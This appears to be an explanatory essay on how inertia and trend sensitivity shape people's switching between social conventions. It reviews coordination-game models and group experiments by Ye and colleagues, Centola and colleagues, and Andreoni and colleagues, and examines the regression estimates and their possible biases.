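# Inertia and Trend Sensitivity in Human Choices of Conventions, and Their Effect on Population Outcomes

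## Conventions, coordination and two further influences on choice

A convention is a shared practice whose value to each person comes mainly from others following it too. For example, people greet each other by shaking hands in some places and by bowing in others. Neither gesture is much better than the other, but two people who meet and pick different ones have an awkward moment, so each person has a reason to do what the rest do. Spelling, word meanings and money work in much the same way.

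Conventions do change, though, and researchers want to know how a population switches from one to another when nobody gains by switching alone. The standard models assume that people look at how many others use each option and mostly choose the one that benefits them more. Psychologists have documented that people also tend to stick with what they chose last time (inertia) and to favour an option that is gaining users, even while few people use it (trend sensitivity). Ye, Zino and colleagues (2021), in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, measured both tendencies in a repeated group game and argued that models of convention change give wrong results unless they include both.

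### Conventions and norms

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known definition of a convention in 1969, and according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026) his account is still arguably the received view in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out in full. In outline, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to, and prefers full conformity once all but one person conform. There must also be another regularity that would have served if everyone had followed it, and all of this must be common knowledge in the group. Conventions are arbitrary because such an alternative exists, as when people who shake hands could have bowed instead.

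Taken strictly, Lewis's wording requires complete conformity, and even his relaxed version allows only occasional exceptions. This makes it hard to study change, because a population halfway through switching from one greeting to another would have no convention. The looser definition given earlier avoids this problem and keeps the assumption on which the models are based, that the value of a choice depends on what others choose.

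Social norms differ from conventions in that other people may punish those who break them. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, explains that conventions can last without punishment because someone who breaks one, by using a word in a private sense or offering money that nobody accepts, is already worse off for failing to coordinate. Duelling and blood feuds went against the immediate interest of the people who took part, and lasted because those people faced disapproval or ostracism if they refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) makes a similar distinction: following a convention is in a person's immediate interest if others follow it, while following a norm almost never is.

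The distinction between conventions and norms is not sharp. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, since people reproach those who let them down. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency to attract sanctions does not make sanctions part of what a convention is. Some norms have no sanctions either. Young uses "norm" for the whole range, and *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) uses the two words interchangeably because the same models serve for both. The distinction is still useful when reading the evidence. Punishment discourages deviation in a way that a count of users does not capture, so an experiment in which nobody can punish anybody applies directly to conventions such as greetings, but only loosely to norms enforced by punishment, such as duelling.

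### The coordination game

People in a population choose between two options. The *status quo* is the one most people use at the start, and the *alternative* is the one that may replace it. When two people meet, each earns 1 if both use the status quo, 1 + α if both use the alternative, and nothing if they differ. The number α is the relative advantage of the alternative. It is positive if the alternative is the better option to share, zero if the two are equally good, and negative if the alternative is worse. α must be greater than −1, because otherwise people would gain nothing by matching on the alternative.

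Now write *p* for the alternative's popularity, meaning the share of the other people who use it. Someone who picks the status quo matches a share 1 − *p* of them and earns 1 − *p* on average. Someone who picks the alternative earns (1 + α)*p*. The alternative therefore pays more when

(1 + α)*p* > 1 − *p*.

Adding *p* to both sides gives (2 + α)*p* > 1, and so

*p* > 1/(2 + α).

This is the best-response threshold. A person who always takes the better-paying option switches once the share of others using the alternative passes it. When the two options pay equally, the threshold is one half, so the person follows the majority. If sharing the alternative pays 50% more than sharing the status quo (α = 0.5), the threshold falls to 40%, and if it pays double, to a third. If it pays only half as much, the threshold rises to two thirds.

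Ye and Zino show that the payoffs need not contain zeros and ones. In any two-option game where matching beats mismatching, 1 + α is the gain from matching someone who uses the alternative, divided by the gain from matching someone who uses the status quo. The threshold then follows as before.

It follows from this algebra that the population is stable when everyone uses the status quo and also when everyone uses the alternative. Even a better alternative can fail to start spreading, because its first user matches nobody. If the alternative offers double the payoff, no best-responder switches to it until a third of the others have.

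Game theorists tend to reserve the term "pure coordination game" for games with equally good options, as *Network coevolution drives segregation and enhances Pareto optimal equilibrium selection* does. In "pure coordination *model*", "pure" instead means that choices depend only on popularity, any difference in the options' value, and random error, not on a person's own last choice or recent changes in popularity.

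### Random error and the logit rule

Real people do not always take the better-paying option. The usual way to allow for this is the logit rule, under which the better option is more likely but not certain to be chosen. If *u*₀ is the payoff from the status quo and *u*₁ the payoff from the alternative, then

probability of choosing the alternative = exp(β*u*₁) / [exp(β*u*₀) + exp(β*u*₁)].

Modellers call β the rationality parameter, though it is really a measure of how firmly the payoff difference governs the choice. At β = 0 payoffs have no effect and the person in effect tosses a coin. As β goes to infinity the rule turns into strict best response, with a jump at the threshold. In between, the chance of picking the alternative rises smoothly with its popularity. For equally good options the numbers come out like this:

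| Share of others using the alternative | β = 0 | β = 5 | β infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| 40% | 50% | 27% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | tie |
| 60% | 50% | 73% | 100% |
| 80% | 50% | 95% | 100% |

The middle column shows the rule's main feature, which is that people make a mistake less often when it would lose them more. Young contrasts this with a simpler rule in which people choose at random at some fixed rate, however much they stand to lose. The "error" can also include inattention, experimentation, odd beliefs, or private reasons that an observer cannot see. A value of β means little without the payoffs it multiplies, since doubling every payoff and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

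Error also makes it possible for a population to leave the status quo. At β = 5, a person who sees no one else using the alternative still picks it about once in 150 choices.

### Popularity and trend

A convention's popularity is how many people currently use it, and its trend is how that number has recently changed. People conflate the two in ordinary speech ("everyone's switching"), but a popular convention can be losing users.

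Suppose the share of other people using an equally good alternative rises from 10% to 20% between one round and the next. A person who goes by popularity compares a payoff of 0.2 with one of 0.8 and stays with the status quo. A person who goes by trend alone switches, because the alternative has gained ten percentage points and the status quo has lost ten. If the alternative had been at 20% for months, its popularity would be the same but there would be no trend to follow. The conflict can also run the other way, as when an alternative falls from 70% to 60% and is still the more popular choice despite the downward trend.

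Trend sensitivity, which Ye and colleagues call trend-seeking, is a tendency to choose an option that is gaining users more often than its popularity alone would explain. It is easiest to see while only a minority uses that option. Once a majority uses it, a person who joins could be responding to either its popularity or its growth.

The definition leaves motives open. Some people may treat growth as a forecast, which makes sense up to a point in a coordination game but takes more foresight than one might expect. If the alternative in the example keeps gaining ten points a round, it will reach 30% next round, when it is still a losing choice, and it won't have a majority until the fourth round from now. Other people may just find a rising option attractive. *From boom to bust and back again*, a 2002 paper on fashions, models trends in which an option's promise comes from how fast it is growing,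 so a widespread option loses its appeal when its growth slows. This loss of appeal fits clothes better than conventions such as handshakes, which people don't give up just because they have stopped spreading.

### Inertia and its look-alikes

Inertia is a tendency to repeat one's own last choice more often than others' choices would explain. Repetition alone does not show inertia, because in a group where nearly everyone uses the status quo, a person who chooses purely by popularity will also keep choosing it. Inertia is also called status quo bias, but that name can mislead here, because someone who has already switched to the alternative has inertia in favour of the alternative.

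Many things besides inertia make people keep their current choice, most obviously a material switching cost. Ye and Zino contrast solar panels, which a household cannot easily remove once installed, with spelling, which a writer can change from one sentence to the next. Switching costs and inertia can look identical in a record of choices. Under the logit rule, charging people 0.2 for changing gives the same probabilities as paying them 0.2 for staying, because both shift the comparison between the options by the same amount. An experimenter therefore has to make switching free to isolate inertia.

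Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler found in *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* that a desire to avoid the costs of moving to a new norm often held back beneficial change. To the extent that those costs come from failing to match others during the changeover, the pure coordination model already includes them, and adding inertia to account for them would count them twice.

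Habit is a possible cause of inertia, but the two are distinct. A habit takes many repetitions to form, whereas a person can show inertia in the second round of an unfamiliar game, perhaps only to avoid thinking the choice through again. A habit also need not involve a convention. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who brush their teeth every morning do so whether or not they expect others to.

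People can also repeat a choice because they have not made a new one. In the basic version of Young's model, one randomly picked person revises their choice in each period. In a population of 100, the other 99 keep their previous choices. Counting these as repeated choices would make inertia look very strong, even though a person's previous choice has no effect when their turn comes. Counting only the occasions when people decide avoids this error. In Ye and colleagues' game, everyone chooses in every round, so this problem does not arise.

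Waiting for others to switch may be the hardest behavior to distinguish from inertia. A person can prefer the alternative and feel no attachment to the status quo, but still hold off because she expects everyone else to hold off. If she became sure that the others would switch tomorrow, she would switch with them, while a person with strong inertia might still hesitate. Data on choices alone, without expectations, will often be consistent with both explanations.

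### From individual tendencies to population outcomes

Even if people have both tendencies, the population would not necessarily behave differently from the pure coordination model, because each tendency can either help or hinder a change of convention. Inertia slows the switch to the alternative, but it also keeps converts from drifting back. Trend sensitivity speeds up the switch while the alternative is gaining users. If a few early users give up on it, however, the status quo becomes the option gaining users, and trend-sensitive people have a reason to return to it.

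A long wait followed by a sudden change is also not enough to establish inertia or trend sensitivity, because models with neither produce the same pattern. Young notes that in the standard models with random error, people follow one norm for long stretches, broken by bursts in which another displaces it. Both the wait and the change come from feedback, the pull towards the majority. While the alternative is below its threshold, most people who stray to it go back the next time they choose. Occasionally enough people stray at the same time to cross the threshold, and the pull then brings everyone else to the alternative.

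A convention can persist in a population even if no one repeats a choice. Young describes how retirements in the United States continued to cluster at age 65 until well into the 1990s, although a legal change in the early 1960s had made the expected benefits about the same for anyone retiring between 62 and 65. Most people retire only once, but each new group of retirees took 65 as the normal age, so the practice could persist without inertia in the sense defined above.

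Ye and colleagues argue that a model with coordination alone can reproduce the population pattern only if it makes individuals behave in ways that real participants do not. Comparing a model with both individual and population behaviour is a stronger test than matching an adoption curve alone, though how much it proves depends on how well the experiment establishes individual behaviour. The effects of inertia and trend sensitivity on populations may not be the same everywhere. In the simulations of *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026), the effect of people's behavioural characteristics depended on the structure of their society, and shortcuts in the social network could either speed up or hinder the spread of a norm. The effects may also differ by outcome. For example, a tendency could delay the start of a change for a very long time without affecting how fast the change runs once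 it is under way.

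## A repeated group game that measured inertia and trend sensitivity

Measuring inertia and trend sensitivity requires watching the same people choose many times while the choices around them change. Ye and colleagues did this with an online game, recruiting 180 people through Prolific Academic, a website for finding paid research participants, and dividing them into 20 groups. Thirty-two recruits never completed the instructions, so 148 people played. The recruits were native English speakers aged 18 to 76, and a session took 20 to 30 minutes.

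### The game

Participants played board members of a company choosing between two products, Eta and Tao. The company would invest in a product only if the whole board voted for it. In each round, every player voted for one product and then saw what share of the other players had voted for each, but not who had voted for which. The game ended when everyone voted for the same product in the same round. If this didn't happen within 24 rounds, the board lost the chance to invest in either.

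Each group of 12 had eight, nine or ten recruits and four, three or two programmed players (bots). The bots acted as a committed minority of 33%, 25% or 17%. Participants knew that the study involved some deception, but not that some of the other board members were bots.

During Stage I, all the bots but one voted with the majority, which helped the group settle on one product. The remaining bot voted for the other product so that the game could not end at that point. Once every participant and all the other bots had voted for the same product in one round, that product became the status quo. This took at most three rounds in 18 of the 20 groups. Stage II began in the next round, when all the bots switched to the alternative, and they voted for it until the game ended.

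Each participant saw the votes of 11 others, so at the end of Stage I the lone dissenting bot gave the alternative a share of 9%. One round later, the bots alone raised that share to 18%, 27% or 36%, depending on how many there were, a rise of 9, 18 or 27 percentage points. The bots did not change their votes after that, so any further trend had to come from the other players.

A second kind of bot, which always voted with the majority, filled the seats of the 32 recruits who had dropped out. These bots also stood in for any participant who was too slow in a given round. Together, the committed bots and the permanent stand-ins filled 92 of the 240 seats, or 38%. The stand-ins may have affected the speed of change, because a player who always follows the majority keeps to the status quo until the halfway point and then switches at once, while real people would probably have switched a little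 less abruptly.

Each participant received £3.50 for taking part. The group also earned a bonus, but only if its vote became unanimous. The bonus started at £12 and shrank by 25 pence a round, and participants split it in proportion to the number of rounds each had spent on the winning product. The two products were worth the same, so neither had a relative advantage (α = 0 in the notation of the coordination game).

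The payoffs differ from those of the standard coordination game, in which two people who both use the status quo earn something whenever they meet. On the company board, a group in which 73% vote for the status quo earns nothing until the other 27% give in. The bots never gave in, so only the alternative could win. A participant who noticed that some board members would never change their votes had a good reason to join them, whatever she thought of the alternative's popularity or trend. A stubborn minority can't block a greeting or a spelling in this way, because people can keep shaking hands with each other while a quarter of the population bows.

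### What the groups did

The alternative replaced the status quo in 16 of the 20 groups. In 15 of those, the change was explosive, meaning that the alternative spread quickly once it had taken off. In three groups, an explosive change came only after a large majority had kept the status quo for several rounds.

The number of bots does not explain these differences. Ye and colleagues highlight three groups that each had three bots. The alternative spread quickly in trial 5, spread after a delay in trial 3 and never took over in trial 2. But random error alone could also produce such differences. With nine or fewer people deciding, one or two stray votes for the alternative at the right moment could be enough to start a switch. The four groups that did not switch within the 24-round limit might also have switched later.

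In their Methods section, the researchers mention six trials without full diffusion, which would leave 14 successes instead of 16. The most likely explanation is that the two counts follow different rules, since a single holdout can prevent unanimity. Ye and colleagues call some participants totally stubborn because they voted for the status quo in every round, including at least two in a row when all the other players had moved to the alternative. A group with such a member has adopted the alternative for most purposes, but it never reaches a unanimous vote or gets its bonus.

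In their analysis of individuals, the researchers avoided this problem by counting consensus among "regular" participants only. This excluded ten people, who were either totally stubborn or missed more than a fifth of the rounds. If two of the six groups had agreed except for an irregular member, then 14 groups reached unanimity, two more adopted the alternative in this looser sense, and four did not adopt it. The article doesn't state this, but it fits both numbers.

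### How often people switched

The switching rate is the fraction of rounds in which a person changes option, excluding the final switch to consensus. On average, participants switched about once every 14 rounds, but most switched less often. Ninety-nine of the 148 participants (67%) had a rate of 4.6% or less, and the other 49 had rates spread widely above that.

The low group contains people who behaved quite differently. Someone who kept the status quo until the last round and then gave in has a switching rate of zero, because the final switch does not count. Someone who joined the bots early, while nearly everyone else kept the status quo, and never went back also has a rate of zero. In a group that never adopted the alternative, a person who switched once in 24 rounds has a rate of 4.2%. So both conservatives and pioneers can have low rates. They rarely reconsidered their choices, as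 one would expect from inertia, but also from people who had made up their minds about which product was going to win.

The other 49 participants typically switched several times and were more willing to try the alternative, even when an overwhelming majority used the status quo. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the population contains two kinds of people, whom they call explorers and non-explorers. But some of the switching may have been an attempt to communicate, since board members could not talk to each other and could only show that they would accept Tao by voting for it.

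### The regression

Switching rates alone do not explain why people switched or stayed. To separate the influences, the researchers regressed a participant's vote in the current round (1 for the alternative, 0 for the status quo) on three predictors: the share of others who chose the alternative in the previous round (popularity), the participant's own vote in that round, and the change in the others' share between the two previous rounds (trend).

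| Predictor | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.073 | 0.050 to 0.096 |
| Popularity | 0.53 | 0.46 to 0.59 |
| Own last choice | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.40 |
| Trend | 0.31 | 0.21 to 0.41 |

All the estimates are statistically significant (p < 0.001). The three predictors together account for 46% of the variation over time in a person's choices (R² = 0.46).

Written as a formula, the result is

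predicted chance of choosing the alternative = 0.073 + 0.53 × popularity + 0.36 × own last choice + 0.31 × trend.

The estimates for own last choice and trend look more alike than they are. Own last choice is either 0 or 1, so having used the alternative last time always adds the full 36 percentage points to the predicted chance of choosing it. Popularity runs from 0 to 1, and trend reaches 1, adding its full 31 points, only if all 11 other players switch to the alternative in the same round. If one of them switches, trend is about 0.09 and adds less than 3 points.

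Suppose 25% of the others use the alternative and that share has not changed. For a person who used the status quo last time, the predicted chance of choosing the alternative is 0.073 + 0.53 × 0.25, or about 21%. For a person who already uses the alternative it is 36 points higher, about 57%. Both people have the same screen in front of them. Now suppose instead that the share has just risen to 25% from nothing. The trend term adds 0.31 × 0.25, which is about 8 points. Some other cases:

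| Others using the alternative | Recent change | Predicted chance, status-quo user | Predicted chance, current adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | down 25 points | 13% | 49% |
| 25% | none | 21% | 57% |
| 25% | up 25 points | 28% | 64% |
| 50% | none | 34% | 70% |
| 50% | up 25 points | 42% | 78% |
| 75% | none | 47% | 83% |

When there is no trend, someone using the status quo is more likely than not to switch only if at least about 81% of the others use the alternative. Someone already using the alternative is more likely than not to stay with it unless that share falls below about 13%. Both thresholds would be 50% for someone who chose by popularity alone.

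In this game, a person's last choice strongly affected their next one, while the trend usually had a small effect. Even a small effect on each person could matter to a group, because everyone who joins a rising option adds to the rise that others see next.

The formula is a straight-line approximation that should work reasonably well in the middle of the range but fails at the extremes. If all the others have just switched to the alternative, the formula gives a current adopter a 127% chance of choosing the alternative. The logit rule always gives probabilities between 0 and 1.

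### Is the trend effect a forecast?

Trend is the latest share minus the share before it, so the popularity and trend terms can be combined:

0.53 × latest + 0.31 × (latest − previous) = 0.84 × latest − 0.31 × previous.

Participants were more likely to choose the alternative when its latest share was high and its previous share was low. People drawn to rising options would do this, but so would people who care only about popularity and try to predict it for the next round. If a person expects a fraction *g* of the latest rise to repeat and gives the expected share a weight of 0.53, the trend gets a weight of 0.53*g*. This equals 0.31 when *g* is about 0.58. A person who expects a little more than half of each rise to repeat would therefore produce the same estimates without finding growth attractive in itself.

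Someone who chooses a rising option because they expect it to become more popular counts as trend-sensitive, and so does someone who just likes rising options. If they learned that the rise was temporary, the first person would ignore it, but the second might not.

### Two simpler tests

Ye and colleagues also tested each tendency separately. For inertia they used the Wald–Wolfowitz runs test (p < 0.0001), which is based on the number of unbroken stretches, or runs, of the same choice. Five votes for Eta and five for Tao produce six runs on average if their order is random, but only two if all the Eta votes come first.

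The test rules out independent choices from round to round, but these were not very plausible to begin with. It is much weaker evidence against the pure coordination model, because a person who always followed the majority would also have two runs in a group that moved once from Eta to Tao. The regression is better evidence for inertia, since it compares people's own last choices while holding popularity and trend fixed.

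A binomial test, which compares a count of yes-or-no outcomes with what chance would produce, gave p ≈ 0.005 for trend sensitivity. This test can have the same problem, because an option that is gaining users often already has a majority. A p-value also doesn't measure the strength of a tendency, so the regression remains the main source for the size of both effects.

### What the bonus rewarded

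A more serious problem is that participants could earn money by behaving as if they had inertia and trend sensitivity. Nobody paid a fee to switch, but each participant's share of the bonus depended on her past votes.

Take a group of nine people who have played ten rounds. Four of them moved to the alternative in round 4 and stayed there, and the other five have kept the status quo throughout. If the first round is worth the full £12, then £9.50 is left when the group agrees in round 11. Sharing it by rounds spent on the winning product gives these amounts per person:

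| | Alternative wins in round 11 | Status quo wins in round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Early mover | £2.05 | £0.54 |
| Holdout | £0.26 | £1.47 |

A holdout gets more than five times as much if the status quo wins. The bots made that outcome impossible, but the participants did not know it. She now has a financial interest in the status quo that she did not have at the start, and it grows with every round she votes for it. If she is sure that the alternative will win, she should still switch at once, since more rounds on the losing side earn her nothing. But while the result seems open and her vote might sway it, she has a reason to keep voting as before, which an observer would record as inertia.

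The bonus also gave people a reason to follow trends, even if they had no liking for rising options. An option that is gaining users is a good candidate for the eventual winner, and if it wins, an early mover in the example earns about £1.80 more than a holdout.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus gives each participant an incentive to be consistent, which makes it plausible to observe both inertia and trend-seeking. They defend the bonus as realistic because early adopters of a real convention often gain status or experience, and groups benefit from settling on something quickly. They also present the game as extra support for tendencies that psychologists had already documented, so their case for inertia and trend sensitivity does not depend on the game alone.

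This is a fair defence of using the game to study situations with similar rewards. It is less convincing for the estimates of 0.36 and 0.31, which combine the tendencies people brought to the game with the effects of its incentives. Such incentives will matter more for some conventions than for others. A programmer who adopts a new file format early may benefit if it succeeds, but a writer gets no similar reward for having used the spelling "center" longer than her colleagues.

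Ye and Zino later warned that experimental data throughout the field depend strongly on the setting and are hard to generalise. Because all the recruits were native English speakers, the original team suggested repeating the study with people from other cultures, who might, for example, conform more readily.

### Personal differences and short records

Stable differences between people can also look like inertia. Suppose half of a population picks the alternative 90% of the time and the other half picks it 10% of the time, with each choice independent of the last, so that nobody has any inertia. Of those who chose the alternative in one round, 82% will choose the alternative in the next round, compared with 18% of those who chose the status quo. Someone who pooled all the choices would mistake this difference in preferences for a very strong effect of last choice.

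The regression uses a fixed-effects estimator to remove any constant liking a person has for Eta or Tao. The estimator compares each person's choices with that person's own average.

Fixed effects bias the estimated effect of a person's last choice downward when the record is short. If a participant votes for the alternative in one round, that vote raises her average, so her votes in the other rounds look low by comparison. A vote for the alternative then seems to make another in the next round less likely. If people toss a coin every round, the true effect of the last choice is zero, but the estimate approaches −1/*T* as the number of people grows, where *T* is the number of choices each person makes after the first. The estimate is −0.5 with *T* = 2 and about −0.08 with *T* = 12.

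Twelve choices per person is about right for this game. If the researchers calculated the F-statistic in the usual way, its value of 494.66, with three predictors and an R² of 0.46, implies some 1,700 to 1,800 independent observations, or roughly 12 or 13 choices per person. So if short records were the only problem, the true effect of a person's own last choice would be somewhat larger than 0.36.

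Other errors can push the estimate upwards. Fixed effects remove a participant's constant preference but not a change of mind. Suppose a participant votes for Eta until round 9, then decides that some of the board will never give up Tao and votes for Tao from then on. None of the three predictors captures her belief about the holdouts, so the regression will attribute much of the pattern to her previous choice. Participants may also have differed in how strongly they responded to others, and fixed effects do not remove that difference either.

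Two features of the game make the overall direction of error harder to predict. A participant's vote can influence the others in her group, whose votes then determine the popularity and trend she sees in later rounds. A unanimous vote ends the game, so groups that agree quickly provide fewer rounds of data. Both features conflict with the usual assumptions behind fixed effects, and the resulting errors could also affect the estimates for popularity and trend.

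The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, especially for trend sensitivity, if they treat each person's choices as separate evidence. All the participants in a group see nearly the same shares, so when the alternative gains three users, the reactions of eight people are not eight independent tests of how people respond to a rise, and the study had only 20 groups.

These caveats don't make it likely that the effect of a player's own last choice is zero, because the estimate is large and the best-understood bias would shrink it. The trend estimate is less certain. It is the least precise of the three, its effect in a typical round is only a few percentage points, and a player who forecast well and was trying to earn the bonus would produce the same pattern.

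### Separating the explanations

The researchers varied the number of bots, but they did not separately vary inertia, trend sensitivity, or the causes of either. Changing the number of bots also changes the alternative's popularity, its initial trend, and the number of people in the group. Finding out what produces the two tendencies would require changing one factor at a time.

Some progress is possible without a new experiment, because the code and data are public in *lzino90/diffusion* (2021). The data include every participant's choice in every round. If people repeated their votes because of the bonus, their own last choice should matter more later in the game, when they have voted for one product in more rounds. Plain reluctance to reconsider could be present from the start. An analyst could also estimate trend sensitivity using only rounds in which the alternative was still well short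 of a majority, and calculate the uncertainty from differences between groups. But the data cannot show whether people liked rising options or were forecasting the winner, because every rise in this game was also a clue about which product would win.

A new experiment should first set the pay so that participants gain nothing from consistency itself. They could earn a few pence each round in proportion to the share of others who chose the same option, with no need for unanimity and no reward for past choices.

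To isolate the effect of trend, the experimenter could program all 11 other players. Every participant would see four of the 11 using the alternative, but participants would be randomly split into thirds that saw different histories. The number would have just risen from two for one third, stayed at four for another, and fallen from six for the last. Popularity would be the same for everyone, so any difference in their next choices would come from the trend. Half of the participants could earn money by matching the choices already on the screen, and the other half by matching the choices in the coming round. The first half would not need to forecast, so if they still preferred the rising option, something other than forecasting must be the reason.

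Measuring inertia requires random variation in people's previous choices. An experimenter can create it by offering each participant a small bonus, for a single round, for choosing one of the two options, selected at random. The bonus will lead some people to choose an option they would not otherwise have chosen. In the next round, there is no bonus and the programmed players behave the same way towards everyone. The experimenter then checks whether participants are still more likely to choose the option that had carried their bonus. Because the bonuses were assigned at random, stable preferences cannot explain the difference, and the analysis does not need fixed effects, which can bias the estimates when each person's record is short. Participants would have to know that the bonus was for one round only, or they might repeat their choice in the hope of getting it again.

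Researchers could also ask people what share of the group they expect to use each option in the next round, and pay them for accurate answers. This would help distinguish people with inertia from those who are only waiting for others to switch. Some participants should play without the question, because it might prompt people to think harder about the others.

Programmed companions let the experimenter learn how individuals respond, but not whether a group of people would change its convention, so she would also need groups of real participants under the same pay rules. Group games suit such comparisons. *Social Tipping Games* (Mlakar, Bolderdijk and colleagues, 2024), a review by the same team, recommends them for testing what causes a group to tip, such as whether the other players can identify the activists among them.

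## Other group experiments on changing a convention

In Ye and colleagues' board game, players saw how the whole group had voted and earned a bonus only if everyone agreed. Other researchers have run games with different payoffs and different information about the group. Their results help show how far coordination can explain, without inertia or trend sensitivity, why people resist a new convention and why they are drawn to one that is spreading.

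### A committed minority in a naming game

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30 players. Everyone in a group saw a picture of the same face. In each round, players met in random pairs and each typed a name for the face. They gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't (*Supplementary Materials*). Each player then saw the name their partner had typed and moved on to a new partner.

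Centola and Baronchelli (*The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, 2015) had already used this kind of game to show that a group can settle on one name without a leader or any reward for group-wide agreement. In groups of 24 where any two players could be paired, everyone came to use the same name in 20 to 22 rounds. In a survey afterwards, every respondent from the freely mixing groups knew the winning name, but none knew how many people were using it.

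In the 2018 experiment, each group first settled on a name, as groups had in the earlier experiment. Confederates of the researchers then all began entering the same new name and stuck to it. The researchers ran five pairs of groups. In each pair, this committed minority made up less than 25% of one group and at least 25% of the other.

The status quo survived in all five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, the highest share among these being 21%. On average, only 6% of the ordinary participants in these groups were using the alternative at the end, and those who tried it tended to go back to the status quo. In the groups with 25% to 27% confederates, between 72% and 100% of the ordinary participants adopted the alternative, and with 31% everyone did. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra confederate changed its convention.

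Centola and colleagues explain this with a rule in which each person remembers the names that recent partners used and picks the most common one. The rule does not include inertia, trend sensitivity or random error. With a memory of 12 interactions, simulated populations tip when about 24% of their members are committed to the new name.

This threshold can be calculated by hand. Suppose a committed minority of 25% uses the alternative name, so that it makes up 25% of the names in circulation. Most people will have met about three users of it among their last 12 partners, but a few will by chance have met seven or more and will choose it themselves. If people who met exactly six choose at random, 3.4% of the ordinary players now choose the alternative. That raises its share of all names in circulation to 27.6%, which leads 5.4% of ordinary players to choose it, and its share keeps rising.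 With a committed minority of 20%, the growth stops while fewer than 2% of ordinary players use the alternative. In a large population, the smallest committed minority that keeps the growth going is 24.2%, the same figure that Centola and colleagues got from their simulations.

The critical mass is low because each person sees only a little of the group. Someone who could see the whole group, and always took the better-paying option, would ignore a minority of 25%, because when two options are equally good, switching is better only once more than half the group has switched. A longer memory has much the same effect as seeing more of the group, and in the simulations the critical mass rises to about 40% when people remember their last 100 interactions. Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a universal number.

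Memory can also be mistaken for inertia. If four-fifths of the population suddenly moved to the alternative, a person who remembers her last 12 encounters would keep repeating her old choice until she had met about nine more partners, because only then would most of her remembered encounters favour the alternative. Two people with the same memories would choose alike whatever each had done before, so her own last choice does not cause this delay. But in a regression that included only the latest popularity and her own last choice, much of the delay would appear as an effect of her last choice. Some of the inertia in Ye and colleagues' estimates could have this source, since their regression included others' choices from only the previous two rounds.

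The memory rule correctly predicted about 80% of participants' choices. That isn't a very demanding test, at least for the five groups that kept the status quo, where always guessing "status quo" would also have done well. A better test would be to add each person's own last choice to the rule and check whether the predictions improve. The public dataset doesn't allow this, because it contains only the percentage of the group using each name over time.

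The researchers simulated people with a bias towards the established name. Even when the simulated people valued a match on that name twice as much as a match on the alternative, a committed minority could still win, and it needed to be only slightly larger than without the bias. This bias differs from inertia because it would pull a convert back to the established name, whereas inertia would help to keep the convert on the alternative.

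### Waiting for others to move

The names in Centola's game were equally good, so nobody lost much if the old one survived. Andreoni and colleagues studied a more troubling case, in which a group keeps a convention its members have come to dislike. In a laboratory, they divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, nearly all with 20 members. In each period, everyone met a random partner and chose blue or green.

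At the start everyone earned more from blue, and every society settled on it. Participants' payoffs then changed to favour green, one by one and at random times, until everybody would have been better off with green. Participants knew about this process from the beginning. But when two partners chose different colours, each paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in the society who chose the other colour, so the first people to leave blue faced the largest penalties.

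The researchers predicted each person's behaviour with a threshold, the share of others who must have left blue before she will leave too:

threshold = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)*b*/*p*.

Here *b* is the benefit of choosing the colour she prefers, *p* is the maximum penalty, and γ is the number of periods by which she thinks her own switch will speed up the change. If she expects to have no influence (γ = 0), the threshold is 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*, which the researchers call the society's tipping threshold. It is 43% if the benefit is 14% of the maximum penalty, and 30% if the benefit is 40% of it.

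A change also needs people who will go first, those whose own threshold is zero or less. When the tipping threshold is 30%, a person will go first if she thinks her switch will save at least a period and a half, but when it is 43%, she has to think it will save about six. If γ varies between people with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, as the researchers assumed in their main prediction, about six people in a society of 20 would go first at 30% and practically nobody would at 43%. The predicted chance of change therefore drops steeply once the tipping threshold passes 35%.

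The results in the nine conditions were as follows:

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferred colours | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
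| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions. In this coordination model, people weigh a benefit against the risk of a mismatch, and the model has no term for a person's own last choice.

The societies that set their own penalties could have lowered them to make change easy, but they raised them over time. Andreoni and colleagues attribute this to the wish to avoid transition costs. Participants were especially likely to vote for harsher penalties after losing a lot from mismatches. A group can thus entrench a convention that harms it, even though its members are only trying to prevent the losses they suffer when others deviate.

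The poll is the most informative condition about inertia. It took place in period 14, when most people were likely to prefer green, and it did not change anyone's payoffs, last choice or current colour. Yet five of six societies then switched, compared with none in the baseline. People in the baseline must therefore have held back largely because of what they expected others to do. A poll might also overcome inattentive inertia by prompting people to rethink their choice, but public information worked nearly as well, and participants received it in the instructions, before they had any choice to repeat.

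These results are also hard to explain with a strict pure coordination model. If choices depended only on popularity, payoffs and random error, a poll would have no effect. The model seems to leave out people's foresight here, and adding inertia wouldn't account for it.

With only six societies per condition, the differences between the milder interventions are weak evidence. In a one-sided Fisher exact test, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance is about 0.008 for five successes against none, 0.03 for four against none, and 0.09 for three against none. The rewards for early movers produced a group of instigators in every society, but in half the societies too few others followed, perhaps because the rewards did nothing for the slightly more cautious people whose support the instigators needed.

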